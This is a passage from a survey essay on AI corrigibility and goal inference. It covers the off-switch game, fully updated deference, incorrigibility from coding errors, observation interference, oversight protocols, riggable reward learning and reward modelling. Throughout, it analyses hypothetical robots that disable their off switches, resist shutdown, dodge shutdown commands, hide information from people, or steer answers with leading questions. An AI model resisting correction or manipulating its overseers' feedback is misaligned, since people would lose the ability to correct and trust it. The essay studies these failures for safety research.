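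Shah and colleagues compare the best policy of each kind, but the best policy is harder to find when there are more policies to search. Separating inference from action lets engineers use standard reinforcement learning for the action part, which is one reason developers of language models train separate reward models. AssistanceZero shows that a single policy can be trained to do both, at least for building houses in Minecraft.

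### The off-switch game

The safety argument rests on a much smaller game. A robot with the fixed goal of fetching coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, even without a survival instinct, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot unsure of its goal would leave the switch alone.

The robot is considering one action and has three options. It can act immediately, without consulting the person. It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. As in any assistance game, both players receive her payoff, but only she knows what the action is worth.

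Suppose the robot believes that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Then

- acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2;
- switching itself off is worth 0;
- waiting for a person who never errs is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Waiting gains 4 over acting because she stops the action only when it is bad. Now suppose she errs at rate e, so that with probability e she stops a good action or allows a bad one. Waiting is then worth

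0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

The robot waits when this is more than 2, which means when e is below 0.4. If it becomes 95 per cent confident that the action is good, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so it waits only when e is below 0.05. In general, a robot that gives the good outcome a probability p of at least one half waits only when e < 1 − p, meaning that she is less likely to be wrong than it is.

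| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a person who never errs | Error rate below which the robot waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 6 | 8 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.01 |

The robot will wait for less reliable people when the potential loss is larger. If the bad outcome meant a loss of 100 instead of 10, a robot at 95 per cent confidence would wait for anyone who erred less than about 34 per cent of the time.

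Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result. If the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that the action might be good and might be bad. They also study a person who makes Boltzmann-style mistakes. If the robot's belief about the payoff is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², it gains this much by waiting:

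gain = σ² × (average sensitivity) − |μ| × (probability that she overrules it)

Sensitivity is how quickly she becomes more likely to allow the action as its value to her rises. The first term therefore grows with the robot's uncertainty and with her reliability. The second term is what the robot would lose if her decisions were unrelated to her interests. In that case, the robot would never gain by waiting.

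A robot is sometimes right to refuse to defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car driving a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't understand driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game (2017)* describes the result as a fine balance, since a robot that is too uncertain defers so often that it is of little use. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable when it was exactly as uncertain as its evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty made it defer more often but reduced its usefulness, and the reduction was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

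Uncertainty matters even more when people are fallible. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), a person communicates her preferences and the robot estimates them with a machine learning model. If she is not fully rational, the robot keeps its off switch only if its estimate includes some uncertainty instead of being a single best guess.

This makes it hard to extract the goal and give it to another system. In the office-supplies game, a second machine needed only the average of the robot's belief, but here the average is not enough. If the designers recorded only that the action is worth 2 on average, a system given this specification would act at once and lose the 4 points from waiting. To keep those points, the designers would have to hand over the whole belief, 60 per cent good and 40 per cent bad, along with a model of the human for updating it. The second system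 would then be playing an assistance game itself.

### Fully updated deference

The robot waits because it expects to learn from the person's decision, and it expects to learn less as its confidence grows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, which is that the person's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information in their game. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

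A fourth option is for the robot to study the person in other ways. Suppose that doing so reduces the payoff by c and leaves the robot wrong with probability d. At the original 60 per cent confidence, this option is worth 6 − 10d − c. If the person errs 10 per cent of the time, waiting is worth 5. A robot that could reduce its own error rate to 1 per cent with c = 0.5 would expect 5.4, so it would disable the switch.

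Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that any sufficiently capable machine will see that it can refuse to shut down, learn what people want and then act on it. This objection is known as the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with a machine that thinks people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When the machine starts making blue paperclips, its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch, which rules out the first theory. If the machine picks one of the other two, it has an even chance of being right, so it may do better to shut down and let people pursue what they want. But it would do better still by refusing to shut down, finding out which theory is true and acting on that. Yudkowsky adds that the machine doesn't have to finish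 learning before it resists, because if it can foresee that it will eventually have all the evidence it can get, it has a reason to protect itself now.

If the machine ends up with the right goal, people can't stop it but wouldn't want to. The danger is that it ends up with a wrong one. In one of the essay's examples, a machine is certain that people want the universe filled with paperclips and is unsure only about the colour. It asks people their favourite colour and, once they answer, no longer needs them.

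In an exchange with Yudkowsky about the essay, Russell objects that such a machine would need a prior that gives zero probability to every goal except three colours of paperclip, which no sensible designer would choose. He adds that if the prior rules out the true goal but includes one that gives people 99.9 per cent of what they could have had, people are still far better off than they would be on their own. He also thinks that having to write a rule for learning the goal, instead of the goal itself, is real progress. Similarly, people can write an algorithm that computes the square root of a trillion-digit number, and prove the algorithm correct, even though nobody can write down the root from memory.

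Yudkowsky agrees that a correct learning rule would probably be much simpler than a full description of human preferences. But he believes that any rule people can state today would end up far from human values, even after updating on all the available evidence. A perfect rule would produce a machine that needs no correction, which is different from a machine that accepts correction. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the crux is whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human goals that nobody can correct.

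Russell's 99.9 per cent is less reassuring than it looks, because he measures closeness by how well people do once the machine has maximised the approximate goal, and nobody can measure that in advance. A reward function could match people's own in almost every familiar situation and still give its highest score to something terrible, as in Hibbard's happy faces example.

### Errors that the person cannot correct

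*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) uses a worked example to show that a single programming mistake can produce an uncorrectable machine. A robot chooses between an option worth 1 and a gamble worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the gamble is worth either 2 or −50. The person knows θ and tells the robot what to do. There is a 10 per cent chance that the programmers have made a sign error, in which case the robot calculates the gamble's value as 2 + 52θ and expects either 2 or 54.

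The faulty robot always gambles, because both of those numbers are greater than 1. The person's orders can change its belief about θ, but the mistake isn't in θ. In 5 per cent of games, the sign is wrong and θ is 1, and she loses 50 from the gamble. Those losses average 2.5 per game across all games, and the best outcome is worth only 2, so she would do better not to use the robot.

A shutdown command alone doesn't help, because the faulty robot treats it as more evidence about θ and carries on. Hard-coding the robot to obey the command helps because the person can order the modest option and then order a shutdown if the robot gambles anyway, for an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But if the robot can find a path on which it never receives the command, it will take that path and the expected loss will return.

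Carey considers rewarding the robot for shutting down. If the reward is large, even a robot without the error shuts down, and nobody gets any value from it. A reward equal to what the robot would have received by continuing works only if avoiding the button leaves it slightly worse off. The scheme fails if the robot gains even slightly by avoiding the button, for example by reusing the button's parts.

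Another safeguard has the robot follow orders for a trial period and act on its own only if its model predicts those orders accurately. Carey points out that a robot might be unable to tell a good action from a bad one. It would treat both as the same action, predict the person's choices perfectly, pass the test and then always perform the bad one. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that is simple enough for programmers to verify and works even when the rest of the system is faulty. The system would also have a slight incentive to keep the module. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't give a design.

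A mistake in a robot's model of the human can also do harm even when the reward function has no bug. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), simulated people chose repeatedly among several options while still learning which they preferred. Robots that took this learning into account reduced losses for all four kinds of suboptimal learner tested. But when a robot assumed that people already knew what they wanted and made only occasional slips, some learners did worse than they would have without help.

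### Is uncertainty the problem?

Ivan Vendrov argues that mistaken assumptions like these are most of the problem and that fully updated deference adds little to it. Suppose the true goal is among those the machine considers possible, and the machine refuses to shut down because it expects to serve people better by continuing. Shutting it down would then be bad for people by their own standards, unless the machine's beliefs are faulty. They might be faulty because of a bug, which would threaten almost any approach to alignment, or because developers select systems for getting things done rather than for having accurate beliefs. Vendrov doesn't claim that the uncertainty approach will work, but he wants critics to specify whether they are objecting to the prior or to the difficulty of keeping a powerful machine's beliefs accurate.

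The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replies that the objection matters because the prior is difficult to choose. Many researchers expect to get the prior or the human model wrong, and they want a machine that accepts correction so that it will be safe when they do. Uncertainty about the reward function doesn't provide this safety. Once the machine has the evidence, its behaviour depends on its learning procedure, so someone still has to write a procedure that would reach the right answer with unlimited data.

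Christiano reports a more hopeful view from a discussion with Russell, that cognitive science might keep up with AI progress, so the best available model of humans is always good enough for the AI systems of the time. Christiano finds this plausible mainly for a short transitional period, or if AI systems do much of the cognitive science themselves.

Vendrov's analysis is logically sound, but it doesn't help the person deciding whether to switch the machine off. A machine that resists because it knows better looks the same to her as one that resists because it is mistaken. She can tell them apart only if she has another way to check the machine's beliefs.

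Deep learning makes this harder because nobody writes the prior. Training searches for a network that scores well. That network would have to stay uncertain about the goal and treat people as evidence about it, but rewarding helpful behaviour doesn't guarantee that it will. Russell replies that future systems may combine deep learning with parts that people can program. AssistanceZero combines the two, but its designers had the correct goals to train it on.

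### When the machine knows something the person does not

The original off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that even a robot helping a perfectly rational person should sometimes act without giving her the chance to switch it off.

In their example, a person asks an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant has obtained some code, and only it knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

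| Her computer | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, she has to decide without knowing which kind it is. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

The pair does better if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. She then knows from being asked that it has the newer code, so she can refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0. The expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, which Garber and colleagues show is the best possible. If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she could make every decision herself and the expected payoff would be (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

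In general, the machine can always defer to the person without loss if she observes everything it observes, and it never needs to defer if it observes everything she observes. Between these extremes, attempts to increase deference can reduce it. Garber and colleagues give cases in which this happens after the person receives more information, after the machine receives less, or after the two gain a limited way to communicate. Their game has only one step and asking carries no penalty, so it doesn't show how often this would happen in practice. But the machines people most need to be able to stop are likely to know a great deal that people don't.

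A helpful machine may also have reasons to limit what a person sees. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, define interference as choosing an action that leaves her less informed than another action with otherwise identical effects. They found three reasons for an assistant that fully shares her goals to interfere:

- It may have private information and no way to pass it on except through what it lets her see.
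- If she chooses whatever gives the best immediate result, it may hide something to find out what she prefers. This reason disappears if she plays optimally or has a channel for telling it her preferences.
- If she makes Boltzmann-style mistakes and would make more of them with complete information, it may hide some of it to give her an easier decision.

Emmons and colleagues avoid calling this interference deception, because a person who knows the assistant's policy can allow for it and ends up less certain but not misled. But few people know the policy of the machine helping them, and they can't correct mistakes that are hidden from them.

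### Learning when to ask

In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), deference doesn't depend on uncertainty about the person's goal. A control layer is added to a trained agent, which is left unchanged. At every step, the layer chooses to "play", which lets the agent act on its own, or to "ask". At the same moment, the human chooses to "trust" or to "oversee". She can replace the agent's action or shut the agent down only if the layer asks and she oversees.

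Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, if the AI gains by switching from asking to acting on its own, the switch can't make the human worse off. The simplest way to meet the conditions is to give both players the same reward, which makes the result nearly true by definition. Their shared reward subtracts a large penalty for each unsafe action and small ones for asking and overseeing. They also show that, whenever the two players can avoid unsafe actions altogether, some pair of policies does so with the least possible oversight, and neither player can reduce that oversight alone without giving up safety.

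They tested the method in a grid world where an agent had learned an efficient route to its destination, and placed lava across the route at three points. The human could recognise lava but didn't know the way, so when she intervened, she chose a safe action at random. The penalty was 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. For a single step, asking is therefore worthwhile whenever the chance of an unsafe action is above 0.2/50, or 0.4 per cent. Unsafe actions fell from about 15 per cent to zero within 2,500 rounds of training. By the end, both players had cut their interventions from about 50 per cent to 28.2 per cent.

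The second test used 144 scenarios in which an AI agent uses tools such as email or smart locks. Overman and Bayati report fewer safety violations here too, but language models played both the agent and the overseer, so nobody has yet shown that the method works with human overseers.

This kind of deference doesn't fade as the machine learns more about the person, because the penalty for unsafe actions stays the same. But the designers have to specify which actions are unsafe in each state, so they again have to write down part of the goal. If they leave out a hazard, the control layer has no incentive to ask about it. And when it acts without asking, the human can't intervene even if she is watching.

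### Correction instead of a check

Someone who extracts a goal can examine it before a machine acts on it. An assistance game has no such step, so its designers rely on people to object when the machine does something wrong, and on the machine to learn from the objection. This approach suits goals that people can recognise in action but can't write down, though it works only while the machine still treats people's reactions as evidence about what they want.

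People may get no warning before a robot stops deferring to them. Suppose the person in the off-switch game errs 4 per cent of the time. A robot that is 60 or 95 per cent confident waits for her, but one that is 97 per cent confident acts without her. The robot's earlier behaviour doesn't reveal how close it was to acting alone, or whether its confidence was justified. The block-building robot that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac analysed can likewise become so confident of the wrong shape that no move by the human will correct it.

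People would need to read the machine's belief, as well as watch what it does, and judge whether that belief is accurate in order to predict the change. This approach was meant to make that check unnecessary. People who would rather infer the goal first could also object that if designers had a prior good enough to lead a powerful machine to the right goal, they could update it on the evidence and inspect what the machine had learned before giving it any power to act.

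## The case for inferring the goal first and acting on it later

In the opposite design, one machine studies people and never acts on what it learns. It produces only a goal specification, an explicit statement of what they want, written as a reward function or a list in words. People read the specification, correct it, and give it to a different machine to pursue. For the person in the kitchen, the first machine might report that she wants to be alert by nine, wants the baby to sleep, and drinks coffee only for the caffeine. If the last item were wrong, she could cross it out before any robot acted on it.

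Shah told AXRP (2020), a podcast about AI safety research, that this reasoning motivated some of his early work at Berkeley, though he no longer agrees with it. He expected a superintelligent system to behave like an expected utility maximiser, so people would only have to decide its utility function, and IRL seemed a natural way to find the right one.

Shah has argued for dividing the problem differently, by first building a system that tries to help and then making it competent. A person can try to help a friend without being able to define what would be best for her. Shah also expects small mistakes to do less harm this way, because a powerful system that maximises a slightly wrong definition of what is best could produce very bad outcomes. Writing down a definition is worth that risk only if the benefits are large enough.

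### What people can do with a written goal

If the goal is written down first, a reader can catch a mistake before it has consequences. Soares found the flaw in Hibbard's plan to maximise happy faces by reading a description of it, without anyone having to build the machine. A reviewer who read in a specification that Carey's gamble could pay 54, when it could really pay no more than 2, might well have questioned it. She could not have caught the error this way if it had been in the code that reads the specification.

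In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues assume that, for many tasks, people find it easier to judge a result than to produce it. For example, many people who could not write a good novel can recognise one. If this assumption holds, the reward function, which represents the goal, should be easier to interpret and debug than the policy, which produces the behaviour.

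The same specification can serve several machines. A shopping robot and a calendar assistant could both use the fact that she wants to be alert by nine, and when engineers build a better planner, they can give it the existing goal. Leike and colleagues count this among the economic advantages of their approach, since any progress in reinforcement learning helps machines pursue goals that people have already taught. But reuse also copies any mistake in the goal into every machine that receives it, and a specification that suits one machine may fail in another.

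Separating inference from action also helps engineers find out what went wrong. If the coffee arrives at ten, they can check whether the specification gives a deadline of seven, which means the agent pursued the goal badly, or ten, which means it inferred the goal wrongly. Leike and colleagues call the difference between the reward function an agent receives and the one its behaviour appears to maximise the "reward-result gap". An agent can have a perfect goal and still behave badly because it explored too little or its training stopped early.

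Researchers have made this kind of diagnosis with Atari games by comparing a reward function learned from human preferences with the game's own score. Across nine games, the two agreed well in Beamrider, Hero and Q\*bert and badly in Private Eye, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. An engineer whose Breakout agent played badly would therefore know to check the learned reward first. The comparison requires the true score, which nobody has for a person's goals.

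Leike and colleagues also point out that CIRL's assumptions can lead back to two stages. If the human can communicate efficiently, the best plan may be for her to transmit θ at the start, after which both players can use ordinary reinforcement learning. But real people aren't aware of all their preferences. This is a problem for both designs, because CIRL assumes that the human knows her reward function, and a person reading a goal specification may not recognise her own goals in it.

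### A learner that gains from one answer

Incentives are another argument for separating inference from action. A machine that learns a goal and then pursues it does better if the goal is easy to achieve, so it may have a reason to influence what it learns.

An example on Arbital, a website about AI alignment, shows a simple form of the problem. A robot has to deliver an item from a shop and doesn't know whether the customer wants it at home or at the office, but gives home a probability of 60 per cent. Delivery to the right place is worth 1 and to the wrong place 0. The robot follows a plausible rule, to find the most likely goal and maximise it, so it sets off for her home. One route passes the restaurant where she is eating lunch. If she sees the robot going the wrong way, she will tell it.

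The robot's present goal is to deliver the item to her home, and by that standard meeting her can only do harm. There is a 40 per cent chance that she will send the item to the office, so passing the restaurant is worth 0.6, while avoiding her is worth 1. The robot will therefore accept any detour with a penalty below 0.4 to avoid her. A helpful robot would instead accept a penalty of up to 0.4 to find her, because the item will certainly go to the right place if they meet, but only 60 per cent of the time if they don't.

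Armstrong calls this the naive "Cake or Death" problem, after a comedy sketch. His agent gives equal probability to two goals, baking cakes and killing people, and it can either bake one cake or kill three people. If it asks which goal is right and pursues that goal, its expected value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If it doesn't ask, it will kill three people, for an expected value of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. But an agent that judges its future actions by its current mix of the two goals counts the cake or the deaths at half their worth. It values asking at only 1, less than the 1.5 it expects from not asking, so it doesn't ask.

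The fix is to judge future actions by what the agent will know about its goal at the time. Arbital describes a way to do this, following Dewey's design, in which the robot considers the evidence about its goal that it will get later as well as the evidence it already has. The robot then values information about the goal just as it values information about traffic. Another approach is to have the robot learn preferences about its own conduct. If asked whether the robot should avoid her so that she can't correct it, the customer would obviously say no.

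A subtler problem can remain after the repair. Suppose Armstrong's agent has worked out that, if it asks, the answer will be "cake". Asking now leads to one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay divided between cake and death, and three deaths are still worth 1.5. The agent chooses not to ask, because its goal changes only when it hears the answer, not when it predicts it.

Armstrong's remedy is a rule he calls conservation of expected ethics. Whatever the agent does, the average of its possible future probabilities for a goal, weighted by how likely each is, must equal its present probability. An honest question to the customer satisfies the rule. There is a 60 per cent chance that the answer will raise the probability of "home" to 100 per cent and a 40 per cent chance that it will lower it to zero, so the average is still 60 per cent. A leading question that always gets the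 answer "home" would raise the average to 100 per cent, so under the rule the robot cannot treat that answer as proof.

### Whether the goal is already fixed

Armstrong then argued that CIRL has the same weakness. If a CIRL robot can predict and manipulate people, he claimed, it can make them confirm whichever reward function is easiest to maximise. He applied this to the delivery robot by assuming that the office trip takes more energy. Suppose the extra energy reduces the reward by 0.3, and the robot can ask either a neutral question, which gets an honest answer, or a leading one, which always gets the answer "home".

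The neutral question is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.88. The value of the leading question depends on how the designers have defined the robot's goal:

| Definition of the goal | Neutral question | Leading question |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver wherever she says when asked | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Deliver wherever she wanted the item before the robot asked | 0.88 | 0.60 |

Under the first definition, the robot gains 0.12 by steering her. Under the second, it loses 0.28, because her answer to a leading question carries no information and the robot is left with its original 60 per cent guess.

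Christiano replied that CIRL uses the second definition, since θ never changes during the game and what the person says is only evidence about it. He added that this protection doesn't require an accurate human model. Suppose the designers wrongly assume that people always report their wishes truthfully. The robot will then believe anything the person says, but it will also expect the same answer however it phrases the question, so it has no reason to phrase it unfairly. Christiano said he couldn't construct any Bayesian agent that behaved as Armstrong feared.

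They disagreed about a harsher example, in which a robot can give someone heroin. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 40 per cent chance she would like heroin, and giving it to her is worth +5 if she would and −5 if she wouldn't. It assumes she reports her tastes correctly 80 per cent of the time, whether or not she has been given the drug. Giving her heroin is then worth 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1, and withholding it is worth 0. The robot would learn the same amount from her report either way, so it withholds the drug.

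The result changes if the robot has one model for predicting what people do and another for interpreting it. The predictive model correctly forecasts that, after a dose, she will say she likes heroin. The interpretive model still treats the statement as 80 per cent reliable, which raises the probability that she likes it to

0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) ≈ 73 per cent.

Giving her the drug now appears to be worth about 2.3, so the robot gives it to her. Armstrong had something like this design in mind. Christiano considered it strange because a single model would normally do both jobs.

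Christiano is right that a robot never expects to gain by distorting its own evidence if it treats the goal as fixed in advance and uses one human model both to predict people and to interpret them. A robot can expect to gain this way, as Armstrong says, if its goal depends on what people will say or if its predictions and interpretations come from models that contradict each other.

Armstrong's concern is also valid for some robots with a single model. A robot that assumes people are perfectly rational, and has to explain why they ask for more heroin after a forced dose, can conclude that people like heroin when someone forces it on them. The robot hasn't manipulated its evidence, because it held the wrong belief before it acted, but the person still gets the heroin. Christiano agrees that a good model of how preferences lead to behaviour is very difficult to specify, and Armstrong said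 he had not yet seen a decent one.

### Learning and earning at once

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) turns these arguments into definitions. A learning process is riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change the reward function it expects to learn. It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent's actions don't affect. By this definition, a CIRL robot that correctly treats θ as a fixed fact has an uninfluenceable learning process.

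An agent can still exploit a learning process that it can't rig. In one of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Either way, the chance that its reward function favours white is one half, so the process isn't riggable. But losing at chess is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the reward and loses on purpose. Armstrong had found a similar gap in his 2015 rule, and he closed it by requiring the averages to balance given any further fact, such as which side the agent is playing.

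Armstrong and colleagues tested the definitions in a small grid world where the agent is a child choosing a career. The child can collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The father stands one square away and the mother two. The standard agent adopts the career recommended by the first parent it asks, and if it asks neither, it values both careers equally. The counterfactual agent pursues the career the mother would have recommended if it had gone straight to her. The researchers treated her recommendation as the correct goal.

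| What the parents will say | Standard agent's own score | Standard agent's true reward | Counterfactual agent's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer equally likely, independently | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, unknown which | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother will say "banker", the standard agent walks over to hear an answer it can already predict, while the counterfactual agent goes straight to the money. When both parents will say "doctor", the standard agent asks neither and takes the money. When the answers are independent, it asks the father because he is nearer, even though he gives the wrong advice half the time. The standard agent does as well as the counterfactual one only in the last case, because the parents agree and neither can mislead it.

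A riggable agent may choose an action that is worse under every goal it is considering. If asking the mother in the first case carried a penalty of 1 under both careers, a simplified version of the agent would still ask her, because it would get 10 − 1 = 9 as a banker, compared with 1 as a doctor if it asked the father.

### A sealed envelope

Armstrong and colleagues explain the remedy with instructions about an envelope. An agent that must maximise the reward function written in an envelope an hour ago can't influence its goal. If it must instead maximise the reward function that will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write the contents itself. In the counterfactual version, it must maximise the reward function people would have written if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own message, but it learns nothing from that message about what they would have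 written.

If one machine infers the goal and people complete the specification before they start a second machine to pursue it, the second machine can't influence the inference. The first machine could, but it gains nothing by making the goal easy, because another machine has to pursue it. If the delivery robot's designers used a separate program to work out the address, and rewarded it only for being correct, the energy needed for the office trip wouldn't affect the program's score. A CIRL robot gets similar protection from a sound definition of its goal and a coherent model of the human, but an outsider can more easily confirm the division of labour between separate machines.

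The protection is incomplete because a machine rewarded for accurate inference may still gain by making people predictable. Suppose the designers check the program's answer against what the customer says at noon, and she changes her mind after a neutral question 10 per cent of the time. A program that asks neutrally will be right 90 per cent of the time, but one that talks her into a firm preference for either address can be right every time. Designers could prevent this by letting the program study only existing records, but then it could not ask her questions or learn from her teaching.

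The goal specification also has to stay fixed once the second machine starts work. Armstrong and colleagues expect that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers have to settle a great deal in advance. If they amend the specification later, the second machine may have a reason to interfere, just as a coffee-fetching robot has a reason to disable its off switch.

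Armstrong designed a form of compensation that removes this reason. When the machine's goal changes from u to v, its new utility function becomes

v − E(v | the change goes through) + E(u | the change fails)

where E stands for expected value. Suppose it expects 9 from the old goal and 7 from the new one. It then pursues the new goal with a constant bonus of 2, so it expects 9 in either case and gains nothing by blocking the change or hurrying it along. The compensation has drawbacks. Just before the change, the machine would sacrifice anything that matters only to the new goal for the smallest gain on the old one. It also has no motive to protect the mechanism through which people change its goals.

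### Reward models

Among common practices, reward modelling is the closest to this proposal. Leike and colleagues describe it as separating the "What?" from the "How?". The reward model learns from a person's judgements what counts as success, and the agent learns how to achieve it. The person doesn't have to watch every attempt or work out which of the agent's actions led to success. Reinforcement learning from human feedback applies the same scheme to language models.

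The reward model and the agent are separate, but they are not usually trained one after the other. In early experiments, agents learned to exploit reward models that had stopped learning, so Leike and colleagues recommend collecting feedback while the agent trains. People can then see the agent using a loophole and close it, but the goal is no longer fixed before the agent acts on it. A later paper, also co-written by Jan Leike and Shane Legg, warns that an agent that learns a reward function while maximising it has an incentive to influence the human feedback. Designers must therefore choose between a fixed reward model, which the agent can exploit, and one that keeps learning, which the agent may be able to influence.

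Leike and colleagues discuss two families of algorithms, TAMER and COACH, that have no separate reward model and instead train the agent more directly from a person's reactions to individual actions. With these methods, the person has to judge whether an action will lead to good results later.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does something similar for language models. Its starting point is the Boltzmann model of human choice, together with a mathematical result. If a model maximises a reward while paying a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour, then its final behaviour determines the reward, apart from a constant for each question:

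reward(answer) = κ × log(new probability of the answer / original probability) + constant

κ sets the size of the penalty. Developers can therefore train the language model on people's comparisons without fitting a reward model first. Suppose κ is 1, and training makes one answer eight times as likely as before and another twice as likely. The implied rewards differ by log 4, which corresponds to an 80 per cent chance that a person prefers the first answer. A developer can calculate an implied reward for any answer, but the goal and the behaviour are now in the same network, so there is no separate component to hand over.

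Even a separate reward model is far from a goal specification that people could read. It takes an attempt at a task and outputs a score. A low score for decaf doesn't show whether the person dislikes the taste or needs the caffeine. People can test the model on more examples, but they can't correct it by deleting a line. Leike and colleagues suggest that natural language could make reward models easier to interpret, but they expect that developers would have to train for this specifically, and the model might learn to produce rationalisations instead. They also suggest that an agent could write out its plan for a person to approve before a separate component carries it out. People could then inspect the agent's plan, but not the goal behind it.

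A reward model also has a narrower scope than a list of terminal goals. It gives meaningful scores mainly for situations like those in its training data, while the list would have to guide a machine in situations nobody has yet judged. Leike and colleagues aim only to let one person communicate her intentions for the task at hand, not everything she values. This narrower aim makes testing possible, because developers can hold back some of her judgements during training and check whether the reward model predicts them. They have no correct answers to check a list of terminal goals against.

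## The case that an inferred goal list cannot be checked

Developers who give a second machine a list of someone's goals need a way to tell the true list from a false one that merely looks right. Jessica Taylor (2023), in *A case for AI alignment being difficult*, and in the discussion that followed the essay, gave reasons to doubt that they have one. Taylor has been a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The argument has four steps:

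1. A machine that is good at helping people may model their goals somewhere in its workings.
2. To use those goals in another system, developers have to get the machine to state them, which researchers call elicitation.
3. Developers train a machine by scoring its output. To train it to state goals, they need a feedback signal that is higher for the true list than for any false one.
4. Nobody has the true list, so nobody knows how to compute that score.

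### Dishes and states of mind

A commenter asked Taylor why human values should be harder to extract from a capable model than other complicated concepts it has learned. She asked in return what task would give a system an incentive to output its true estimate of those values. She wrote that nobody has correct answers to score the output against, because values are "mind states not behaviors". Washing dishes without breaking them is easier to reward, since anyone can check whether the dishes are clean and intact.

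Taylor's reply depends on what she means by values. She assumes that the human brain contains one or more parts that roughly maximise expected utility, and she counts what those parts aim at, such as avoiding pain, as the person's values. On this definition people can be wrong about their own values, and they often have a reason to misstate them, because their society rewards some answers and punishes others. She thinks the motives in the brain are harder to fake than stated values. Another commenter doubts that people misstate their values very much, and suspects that members of brutal societies mostly meant what they said.

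The argument largely depends on how a person's values are defined. If her values are whatever she would say they are, researchers can collect the correct answers by asking her, and Taylor agrees that predicting those answers would then be a reasonable training objective. If there is no unified "what I want" behind her answers, as *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* suggests, there is no true list of goals for a training signal to favour. The argument applies fully only if she has definite goals but can't reliably report them.

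Even then, her goals are facts about her brain, and researchers lack a way to measure them. Taylor expects psychology and neuroscience to reveal more about what these parts of the brain do. She presents her picture of the brain as a working assumption and admits that it is "in some ways problematic".

### Helping well and reporting well

A machine's success at helping someone does not prove that it could state her goals correctly. Acting on a goal and reporting it are different outputs, and training for helpfulness scores only the action.

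Suppose developers score a household robot only on how well it helps a person, but also have it print her goals on a screen. One version prints "she wants to be alert by nine" and another prints "she loves the taste of coffee". If both bring her the same coffee at the same time, they get the same score. More training will make the coffee better, but it won't reward either version for changing what it prints.

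The developers could also score the printed list on how well it predicts the robot's own actions. This would discourage nonsense, but it compares the list with the robot's behaviour, not with the person's goals. A robot that had misunderstood those goals would still score highly if it reported its misunderstanding accurately. Giving the list to another machine and observing the results is a different test, which has its own difficulties.

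Ordinary helpful behavior is also poor evidence of terminal goals. Taylor argues that agents with very different values behave alike while they comply with what others expect of them. A person and an AI system doing the same job, for example, aim at much the same things. Their terminal goals matter more when they stop complying and start to reshape the institutions around them. If Taylor is right, a helpful machine's records will rarely include the situations that would best distinguish a true goal list from a false one.

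### A component labelled "utility function"

Engineers could try to avoid needing a report by building the machine with a separate component for the person's goals, then reading it after training. Paul Christiano and the engineer Jacob Cannell debated in 2015 whether a component labelled "utility function" would really contain one.

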